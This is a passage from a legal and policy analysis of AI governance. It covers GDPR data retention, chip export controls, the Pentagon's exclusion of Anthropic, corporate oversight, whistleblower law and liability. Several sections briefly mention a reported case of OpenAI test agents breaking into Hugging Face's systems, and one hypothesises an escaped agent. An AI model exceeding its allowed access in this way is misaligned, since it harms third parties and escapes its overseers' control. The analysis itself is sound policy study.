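LawAI's proposal that developers keep evidence of an incident for five years could conflict with this rule. A legal obligation is one of the GDPR's six legal bases for processing personal data, but only if the obligation comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so a California statute wouldn't count. A developer holding Europeans' chats would instead have to rely on legitimate interests and justify the five-year retention. It could probably do so for the records of a serious break-in, but not for everybody's conversations.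 A similar problem arose in May 2025, when a judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy obligations, and the duty to keep new chats ended that September.

Privacy law also limits how developers can check users' identities. A developer may want to know who is using a model that is good at hacking, and OpenAI began asking some business customers for government ID in 2025. If the check compares a face with the photo on the document, it uses biometric data, which usually requires explicit consent under the GDPR. Illinois also requires written consent for face scans and lets people sue for $1,000 or more if a company doesn't get it. But a developer can also be fined for checking too little, as OpenAI was when the Garante penalized it partly for not checking users'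 ages.

Sharing information about incidents is even harder. If a developer bans a user who seems to be planning an attack, it may want to warn competitors, but the user's name and messages are personal data. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services can reveal the contents of customers' messages. An exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury covers disclosure to the government, but not to a competitor. Courts haven't clearly settled how far the act applies to chatbots.

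Developers can work around much of this. The GDPR recognizes fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. A warning about how an attack works, without the user's name or messages, raises few privacy problems. Records of what agents do in a closed test often contain little personal data, although the leaked images show that a developer can't assume this. A company could also cite privacy to refuse an investigator's or researcher's request that the law would let it grant, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the law required the refusal.

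### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its version on October 21, 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the main changes that would affect AI developers.

| | GDPR now | Council's version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for AI | Developers rely on legitimate interests, but this is disputed | The law would name legitimate interests as a possible basis for developing and operating AI |
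| Sensitive data, such as health information, in training | Banned unless an exception applies | Allowed if it is there incidentally; the company must delete what it finds or, if it can't, keep it out of the model's output |
| Breaches a company must report to the authority | All, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Only those likely to cause a high risk |
| Deadline for reporting | 72 hours | 96 hours |

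Supporters and critics disagree about how much the new legal basis would change. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' interests would automatically outweigh people's rights. Cornelißen thinks companies would still have to weigh their interests against those rights, because the legitimate interests rule requires it. Cornelißen's reading fits the wording better, but the clause would still make it harder for a regulator to argue that a developer's training has no legal basis, which was one of the Garante's central complaints about ChatGPT. The clause also covers operating a model, so developers could cite it when they keep chat logs to look for misuse.

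The change to breach reporting would matter more for safety incidents. OpenAI could argue that 53 unlisted images, most of them removed, didn't put anyone at high risk. If an authority agreed, a similar leak of Europeans' images would no longer have to be reported under the GDPR.

The text could still change a good deal. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that member states opposed the AI clause in April. *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) describes a draft dated May 21 in which the clause was back. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's final version. Rudl expects the European Parliament to agree on its position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council can begin negotiating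 only then. If Ireland takes up the complaint about ChatGPT's training before they finish, it will have to apply the GDPR as it stands.

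## Do export controls and procurement law reach models?

In the United States, export control law gives officials some say over who gets the chips used to train AI models. The Commerce Department can stop a company from shipping advanced chips abroad before anyone has trained a model on them. Officials can also influence developers through procurement law, the rules on what the government buys and from whom. In 2026 the Pentagon used it against a developer that wouldn't drop two of its own safety limits.

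### How an export license works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of more than 3,000 controlled items and decides which countries each item can't be sent to without a license. When a company applies for a license, BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. Even an unlisted item can need a license if the buyer is on a separate list of restricted companies, or if the seller knows the item will help make certain weapons.

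"Export" has a broad meaning. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey for LawAI, explains that it can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States or posting non-public data on the internet. The exporter is usually the person in the United States who decides to send the item, but the licensing rules still apply after the item leaves the country. If a Malaysian dealer buys a server full of controlled chips and forwards it to China, the dealer needs a license. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

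A willful violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the penalty, unlike SB 53's, grows with the size of the deal.

But a developer exports nothing if it buys its chips in Texas and trains and tests its model there. Export controls would not have required OpenAI to get permission for the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

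### Why safety proposals start with chips

A model is a file that anyone with access can copy in hours, but the chips used to train it are expensive, scarce and hard to hide in large numbers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the chip supply chain with the one for nuclear material. Each type of nuclear equipment that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

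Belfield would use this scarcity to enforce safety rules. At home, a company could collect enough chips for a frontier training run only if it accepted risk assessments, security standards and outside tests. Abroad, an international agency would check that each country enforced similar rules. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without a certified system couldn't import the best chips. The proposal is based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they accept inspections and don't build weapons.

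To make this work, officials would need to know where the chips are. Belfield suggests starting with a register that gives each advanced chip a unique number, then adding random audits and eventually building security features into the chips. An auditor could also send a coded query to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run.

The plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power in a few places. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed, or if developers learned to spread a training run across many small sites. The domestic half also needs a legal basis other than export control, which doesn't apply to an American company buying chips for use in the United States.

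### Chips and rented computing

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In January 2026 it loosened them for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind the company's best. BIS began to review applications to sell these chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse. A seller could send China no more than half as much of a product as it sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory had to check the chips' performance. A separate 25% tariff applied to chips that passed through the United States on the way to China. None of these conditions required a buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities.

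A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent access to one. BIS has long held that letting a customer use a computer over the internet isn't exporting the computer. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's most advanced chips in an Indonesian data center. The chips went to Indonesia, which could lawfully receive them, and only data traveled to and from China.

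There are exceptions. In May 2025 BIS warned that a company may need a license if it knows that its chips will train models for a Chinese customer's weapons or military intelligence work. But a cloud company often can't see what its customers are training, and a customer with military plans is unlikely to disclose them. In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licenses for using controlled chips remotely as well as for shipping them.

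### Weights, open models and copying

For a few months, the United States had an export rule that covered models themselves. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries, using the threshold of 10^26 training operations that SB 53 later adopted. A developer running such a model on servers abroad would have been an exporter, and BIS could have required better security before approving the transfer.

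Companies had until May 15 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, which left no export control specific to frontier weights. The general rules still applied, so a developer needed a license to send a closed model's weights to a restricted Chinese company, but not to an ordinary business in most countries.

Even the Diffusion Rule excluded open-weight models, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open one. The first exclusion follows from an older principle that, as Bullock and colleagues explain, export regulations generally don't apply to software its owner has released to the public without restricting redistribution. An American developer can therefore publish weights for anyone to download, including people in China, even though it might need a license to give the same file privately to one Chinese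 company. The usual justification is that no one can control knowledge once it has been published. But a safety rule could make a difference earlier, when the developer decides whether to publish, and export law gives officials no general power to intervene at that point.

Export controls on model weights also don't stop a company from training its own model on a rival's answers, because ordinary chatbot answers aren't on the control list. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. A developer can block the accounts or sue for breach of its terms of service, but if it wins, it would have to collect damages from a company that may have no American assets.

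### The enforcement record

Most of the big export control penalties have been for hardware and the tools to make it. Cadence, which sells chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over chipmaking equipment that reached China's largest chipmaker through South Korea.

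Prosecutors have also pursued smugglers of finished chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 it charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, over a scheme that allegedly involved $2.5 billion of servers, at least some of which went to China.

It's hard to know how many chips get past the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. At $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion. If the Supermicro charges are right, one group handled goods worth a large fraction of that total before anyone stopped it. The center also found that BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia,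 a main route for smuggled chips.

### What a three-month lag can tell us

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. More than four years of chip controls have therefore not kept a Chinese developer far behind on the abilities that public tests measure. If American officials hoped the controls would give them years to make frontier models safe, that has not happened.

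The figure doesn't show how large the gap would have been without controls. Moonshot might have been level or ahead if it had had all the chips it wanted. The figure also doesn't show why the gap is small. Moonshot could have relied on older chips it bought legally, rented chips, smuggled chips, better methods or copied answers, and each explanation would call for a different change in the law. In the same comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Amazon can buy any chip it likes, so access to chips isn't the only thing that determines a developer's position.

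Benchmarks also don't measure scale. A country with fewer chips may train an excellent model but be unable to run a million copies of it, which matters if the danger comes from large teams of agents. Comparisons of public models miss whatever developers in either country have kept back. Even among public models, the gap depends on the task. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

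### Holding China back, or reaching an agreement with it

The controls apply to China whatever its developers do about safety. Critics argue that this undermines the kind of agreement Belfield wants. The Chinese government has no reason to accept inspections if they can't earn it access to chips. The controls also give it reasons to hide its computing power and build its own chip industry, and in 2025 it told some of its largest technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. An international register would have more trouble tracking factories that China builds without American tools.

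Supporters of the controls reply that the United States needs something to offer. If China could already buy every chip it wanted, access to chips would be worthless in a negotiation. A lead also gives American developers some room to slow down for safety without falling behind, although a three-month lead doesn't give them much.

The reply holds only if American officials are willing to trade access to chips for safety commitments and tell China what it would have to do. In January 2026 they relaxed the controls in return for a share of the sales revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security could still add safety conditions to later licenses without a new statute. China would have to value American chips enough to accept those conditions, and it will value them less as its own improve.

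### LawAI's survey of federal powers

Bullock and colleagues asked whether the federal government could use existing powers to track and license AI hardware, the training of frontier models, and their release. They concluded that a complete system would need new legislation, though several existing powers could supply parts of one.

| Existing power | What it could do | LawAI's estimate in 2024 |
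|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, information gathering | Make developers report training runs and test results | Already in use; reasonably likely to be used further |
| Defense Production Act, priorities and allocations | Decide who gets scarce chips or whose orders come first | Reasonably likely to be used |
| Export regulations | License exports of chips, software and data | Already in use; likely to be used further |
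| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Impose sanctions during a declared emergency | Already in use; may be used further |
| Conditions on federal money | Require contractors to follow safety rules | Reasonably likely to be used |
| FTC powers | Study the industry | May be used for tracking, unlikely for licensing |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Shut down or seize devices in a national emergency | Unlikely to be used |

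These are guesses about whether officials would try, and the survey doesn't estimate how likely a court would be to let them. Some are already out of date. President Biden had issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, that made developers report on their largest models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress also has to keep renewing the act, and the version that LawAI reviewed was due to expire in September 2025.

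The Defense Production Act's power to allocate materials comes closest to Belfield's domestic plan. In theory, officials could give scarce chips only to developers that met safety standards, or order the others to work on something less dangerous. Bullock and colleagues think this is unlikely because no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the act's power over contracts to increase production of masks and ventilators, but did not use it to restrict any industry.

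Another part of the act could help developers that want to slow down together. Competitors that agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law. The act gives them a defense, but only if they are following a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Bullock and colleagues suggest that developers could use such agreements to share safety research, pause, or set a common pace for larger training runs.

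### When a buyer objects to safety limits

Conditions on federal money can make a contractor adopt or remove safety rules. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that Anthropic had loosened for national security customers. Those terms still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use".

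According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that it had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise the department might exclude it as a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. In the second case, the department would have been removing safety limits with a power that LawAI considered for safety licensing. It is unclear whether the act can make a company supply something it doesn't normally sell, and a version of Claude without those limits might have been such a product.

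After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government later conceded that no statute allowed so broad a ban on contractors. The department also formally excluded Anthropic under two procurement laws, which Congress wrote to keep spies and saboteurs out of government computer systems.

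Procurement law can reach a model's safety limits because it lets officials exclude a supplier if somebody could interfere with its product and stop it from working. A developer that limits how a customer uses its model, and trains each new version itself, could in principle make the model refuse a military order. Officials can call that possibility a security risk even if the developer has stated its limits openly. The exclusion also extends to contractors that would have built the model into military systems, so the developer loses their business too. Anthropic feared that it could lose 50% to 100% of its defense-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026 if the full set of restrictions stood.

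Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers said one of the two designations left contractors free to use Claude for work outside the department. The lawyers said contractors could even use it as a general tool to write software for the department's own security systems.

### Two statutes and two courts

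Anthropic challenged the exclusions separately because Congress sends disputes under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the designation made under the older law on August 27. The appeals court voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the one made under the 2018 act (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

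| | Older law (10 U.S.C. § 3252), San Francisco | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713), Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Do openly stated contract limits count? | No, the law is aimed at covert sabotage | Yes, if the company could "manipulate" the product so that it doesn't work |
| Did the government punish protected speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
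| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had one before the exclusion | Yes, a later chance was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion stays in place |

The first two differences come partly from the statutory wording. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. It held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions were irrelevant. The courts' disagreement about speech is harder to explain by the wording, since both were considering the same dispute.

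Lin and the appeals court also drew different conclusions from how Claude works. Anthropic showed that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that the department and its contractors test each new version before using it. Lin saw no basis for expecting sabotage. The appeals court answered that the department will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. Every developer shapes its models this way, and training a model to refuse certain tasks, a standard safety measure, is the kind of thing the majority described.

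Judge Karen Henderson's dissent would have limited the 2018 law to deceptive acts. The word "manipulate" comes after verbs such as "sabotage", and Henderson thought it should have a similar meaning. Otherwise, she warned, the company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and being treated as a security threat.

The best argument for the Pentagon is that soldiers can't depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argues that a critical supplier shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the department to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do and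 Anthropic had offered to help with, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude. The majority answered that checking every contractor's use would be slow and uncertain, so the secretary could choose "a clean break".

Safety statutes don't protect a developer in this position. SB 53 leaves the content of a safety framework largely to the developer, so a developer that wants federal contracts can leave out any limit that officials dislike. A state could require the limit by law, but federal law generally prevails over conflicting state law.

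### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November.

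The court had not announced a decision on the request by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. But three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts refuse most requests for rehearing.

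If the court agrees to reconsider the case, it will normally cancel the panel's judgment in the meantime. The exclusion would probably stay in force, because the court refused in April to suspend it. A final ruling for Anthropic would let a developer state its limits openly without being treated as a security risk under the 2018 law, but the Pentagon could still refuse to buy the developer's models.

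## Can company law hold a developer to its safety duties?

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, but a company can act only through people. The rule works only if someone inside the company is responsible for obeying it, staff can tell outsiders when the company breaks it, and the company can pay for the harm it does. SB 53 mostly leaves these matters to older law on companies, employment, bankruptcy and insurance.

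### What directors have to watch

OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, as most big American companies are, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. Directors usually aren't personally liable for bad decisions. But since a 1996 case about the health care company Caremark, they can be if they make no real effort to learn whether the company obeys the law, or if they knowingly ignore warnings that it doesn't.

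The leading modern case involved Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker linked to a 2015 listeria outbreak that killed three people. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular way of hearing about food safety. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder's lawsuit against the directors go ahead. Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two 737 MAX crashes, and their insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

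The duty doesn't cover every danger. In a 2009 case over Citigroup's mortgage losses, a Delaware court refused to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk, because taking risks is their job. A board that approves a dangerous but lawful model can use the same defense, but it would be much harder to defend knowingly letting the company ignore its published framework, which breaches SB 53. The act could therefore worry directors more than its $1 million penalty alone would. It also makes it less plausible for directors to claim they didn't know, because large developers must share certain internal safety complaints with their officers and directors every quarter.

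Only stockholders can bring this kind of claim, and they bring it on the company's behalf. The Boeing settlement went to Boeing, not to the passengers' families. Hugging Face couldn't have used the oversight duty against OpenAI's directors unless it had owned OpenAI stock.

### Companies with a public purpose

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must consider more than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

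Public benefit corporation law permits directors to put safety first more than it compels them to. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), draws a comparison with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern, but they could also have accepted the money, since a Delaware court will uphold an informed, disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would have made it.

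Only stockholders can sue over the balance, not the other people the company affects. Under Delaware law, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on November 18, with trading due to begin the next day. At that price, 2% of the company was worth roughly $28 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Going public therefore gave many more investors the power to sue to enforce Anthropic's purpose, including any advocacy group that buys $2 million of its stock.

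Such a group would have little precedent to rely on. The listed public benefit corporations that ABC News names, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and have never had to decide whether to delay a dangerous AI model.

### OpenAI's promises and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI began as a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in its October 2025 restructuring. They allowed the restructuring after OpenAI made commitments about who would control the new company and how it would handle safety. Anthropic was never a charity and designed its own controls.

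| | OpenAI's 2025 commitments | Anthropic's October 2026 filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority; the founders have the deciding vote on the rest |
| What may directors consider in safety decisions? | Only the mission | Stockholders, people affected, and the mission |
| Who can stop a release? | A safety committee of the nonprofit's board | The company's board, whose majority the trust can replace |
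| Who outside the company can enforce the arrangement? | The two attorneys general | Mainly stockholders |

On paper, OpenAI's commitments are stricter, because its directors may not trade safety against profit and a public official can hold them to that. But the safety committee already existed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The committee's power to stop releases didn't help because the agents were in a test, though it can also demand safeguards during development.

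The commitments may also change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify them because its structure prevented it from getting a good price for its shares.

The trustees of Anthropic's trust have no financial stake in the company and can remove the directors they elect. But the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that they can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the four current trustees are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former Federal Reserve chairman and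 a physicist.

The founders' share limits pressure from Wall Street because ordinary stockholders can't outvote it. It expires once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, much depends on whether the founders would accept a large loss for safety, and no law requires them to.

### Naming someone responsible

The EU's Code of Practice deals more directly with responsibility inside the company. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to say who oversees the most serious risks at board level, which executives are responsible for managing them, who monitors them, and who checks that the system works. It also agrees to give these people enough staff, money and computing power.

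The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates the people who take risks from those who check them, as banks separate traders from risk managers and auditors. After an accident, an investigator could ask a named executive for the records. But the code is voluntary, and the EU AI Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the company, so an executive who ignores a warning might lose their job but wouldn't owe the AI Office a fine. California's SB 53 also requires a developer's safety framework to describe internal governance, but lets the developer decide what that means.

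### What investors have to be told

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company that sells shares with a misleading filing, without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. Suppose Anthropic's filing had wrongly stated that it ran a certain safety test, and the shares fell 10% below the offering price when the truth came out. Buyers of the 980 million shares could claim up to $8.30 each, or about $8.1 billion in total, which is more than 8,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

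Anthropic could reduce that figure by proving that something else caused the fall. It could also point to the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But general warnings don't excuse a company that hides a problem it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, which had warned that privacy failures could happen without revealing that one had already happened.

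A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule also requires listed companies to disclose a material breach of their own systems within four business days of deciding that it is material. Theft of an unreleased model's weights would very likely qualify, whereas under SB 53 it often wouldn't be reportable until somebody was hurt. The securities rule doesn't help when a developer's agents break into another company, unless the developer's own systems are also at risk or the consequences for its business become material.

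All of this protects investors. If a false statement about safety doesn't affect the share price, investors have no loss to claim, however much danger the public was in. OpenAI and other private developers don't have to publish such reports, but they still can't lie to the investors who buy their shares.

### Who can speak

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing certain employees for reporting danger or making them sign away the right to report it. The employees must have good reason to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report the problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, or someone else in the company with the authority to address it. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company.

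Few people qualify for the whistleblower protections in California's AI safety law. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the bill passed, narrowed them. Earlier drafts covered any employee, contractor, officer or board member. The final act covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A data center technician who noticed an escaped AI agent wouldn't qualify, nor would a freelance tester.

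The Public Press compared SB 53 with whistleblower laws for airlines, cars and railroads, and found that it protects fewer people in narrower circumstances. An employee can report a danger or a breach of the act before any harm occurs, so the Public Press goes too far when it argues that the act mostly protects reports made after somebody has been hurt. But an employee who expects a model to kill ten people would need protection from another law, because ten deaths fall below the act's threshold for a catastrophe.

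Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defends the compromise. He told the Public Press that developers worried about trade secrets and about being drawn into public disputes, and that protecting too many people would invite abuse. His argument would be stronger if the act protected people who went to the press, but it protects only reports to officials and within the company. The California Legislature also exempted covered employees' reports from the state's public records law.

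California's older ban on punishing employees who report suspected violations of the law fills part of the gap because it covers every employee in every industry, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. If an OpenAI network engineer had told the attorney general in May 2026 that agents were breaking into other companies' computers, the ban would probably have protected her even if she didn't have a safety job, because she could reasonably have thought the break-ins were illegal.

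If she had reported only that the test environment looked weak, her protection would have depended on what OpenAI had promised in its framework. If OpenAI had promised strong containment, weak containment could have been a breach of SB 53, and the general law would have protected her. Without a specific promise, she might have had no protection. A vague framework therefore makes it riskier for staff to speak up and harder for the state to sue. New York's general law is broader and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

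Lawyers disagree about what an employee punished for whistleblowing can recover under SB 53. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* lists damages, court orders and attorney's fees, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the act for lacking compensatory and punitive damages. This matters because AI researchers receive much of their pay in stock. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Senate in 2024 that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they agreed not to criticize the company. OpenAI has since dropped that practice, but SB 53 doesn't address it, according to the Public Press.

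### Europe and Congress

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects a much wider group, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and board members. Since August 2026 it has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. If a company punishes somebody who made such a report, the company has to prove that it acted for another reason. The directive also protects some people who go to the press, for example when the public is in imminent danger.

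EU whistleblower protection works through each member state's own law, so it mainly helps people who work in Europe. A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a tip, but if her employer fires her for it, she would probably have to rely on California law, which may not cover reports about breaches of a European statute.

The main proposal in Congress is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses or dangers to public safety, even if no law was broken, and would let them seek reinstatement and double back pay. It isn't law, and it will lapse in January 2027 if this Congress doesn't pass it.

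The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a federal law, lets employees and contractors of listed companies sue over retaliation for reporting that the company is misleading investors. An Anthropic researcher who reported that the company's filing misdescribed its safety testing could now use that law, even if her job had nothing to do with safety.

### A $10 billion harm and a $200 million company

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's debts. Suppose a parent company worth $300 billion runs its riskiest AI tests through a subsidiary that holds $200 million, and the subsidiary's agents cause $10 billion of damage. Even if the victims win every lawsuit and nobody else has a claim, they share $200 million, or two cents for each dollar they lost. The parent loses the subsidiary and keeps the rest of its $300 billion.

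The arrangement also weakens the subsidiary's incentive to be careful. If the chance of the accident is 1% a year, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but the subsidiary can expect to lose only $2 million. A precaution that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, but the subsidiary wouldn't buy it because its own losses would fall by only $1 million. Economists call a company in this position "judgment-proof".

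Courts sometimes make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts if the parent treated the subsidiary's money as its own or deliberately left it too poor to meet its likely debts, though judges do this reluctantly. Victims have a better argument if the parent's own engineers designed or supervised the test, because the parent is then responsible for its own carelessness. SB 53's rule on affiliates doesn't make one affiliate pay another's penalties.

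The biggest developers can pay larger judgments than the subsidiary in this example. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public, enough to pay a $10 billion judgment. It had also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power. If a catastrophe bankrupted the company, its suppliers would probably compete with the victims for its remaining assets, and each victim would get less.

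### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)). Lawsuits were only part of the trouble, since the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025 while its monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

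The bankruptcy filing automatically paused private lawsuits against the company. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that families had settled earlier in 2026. They were probably better placed than anyone whose claim was still open. An injured person with no judgment usually ranks with ordinary suppliers, behind secured lenders and the cost of the bankruptcy itself. It was unclear from early court filings how the company would treat the lawsuits. The pause generally doesn't protect other defendants, so anyone who had also sued Google could continue that case. States can also keep enforcing their laws against a bankrupt company, though they can't freely collect penalties.

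The company then sold its main assets at auction. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs won the chatbot platform and its AI models with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million, partly for a license to some of the technology. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, puts the cash part of the winning bid at $24.7 million. That cash and Disney's bid total about $45 million, which is less than the company's debts, not counting the lawsuits. In August the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

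The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) shows that the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the judge approved this at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8, the buyer could keep running the models without paying for most of the harm they had already caused. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale, but mainly to protect children's chat records.

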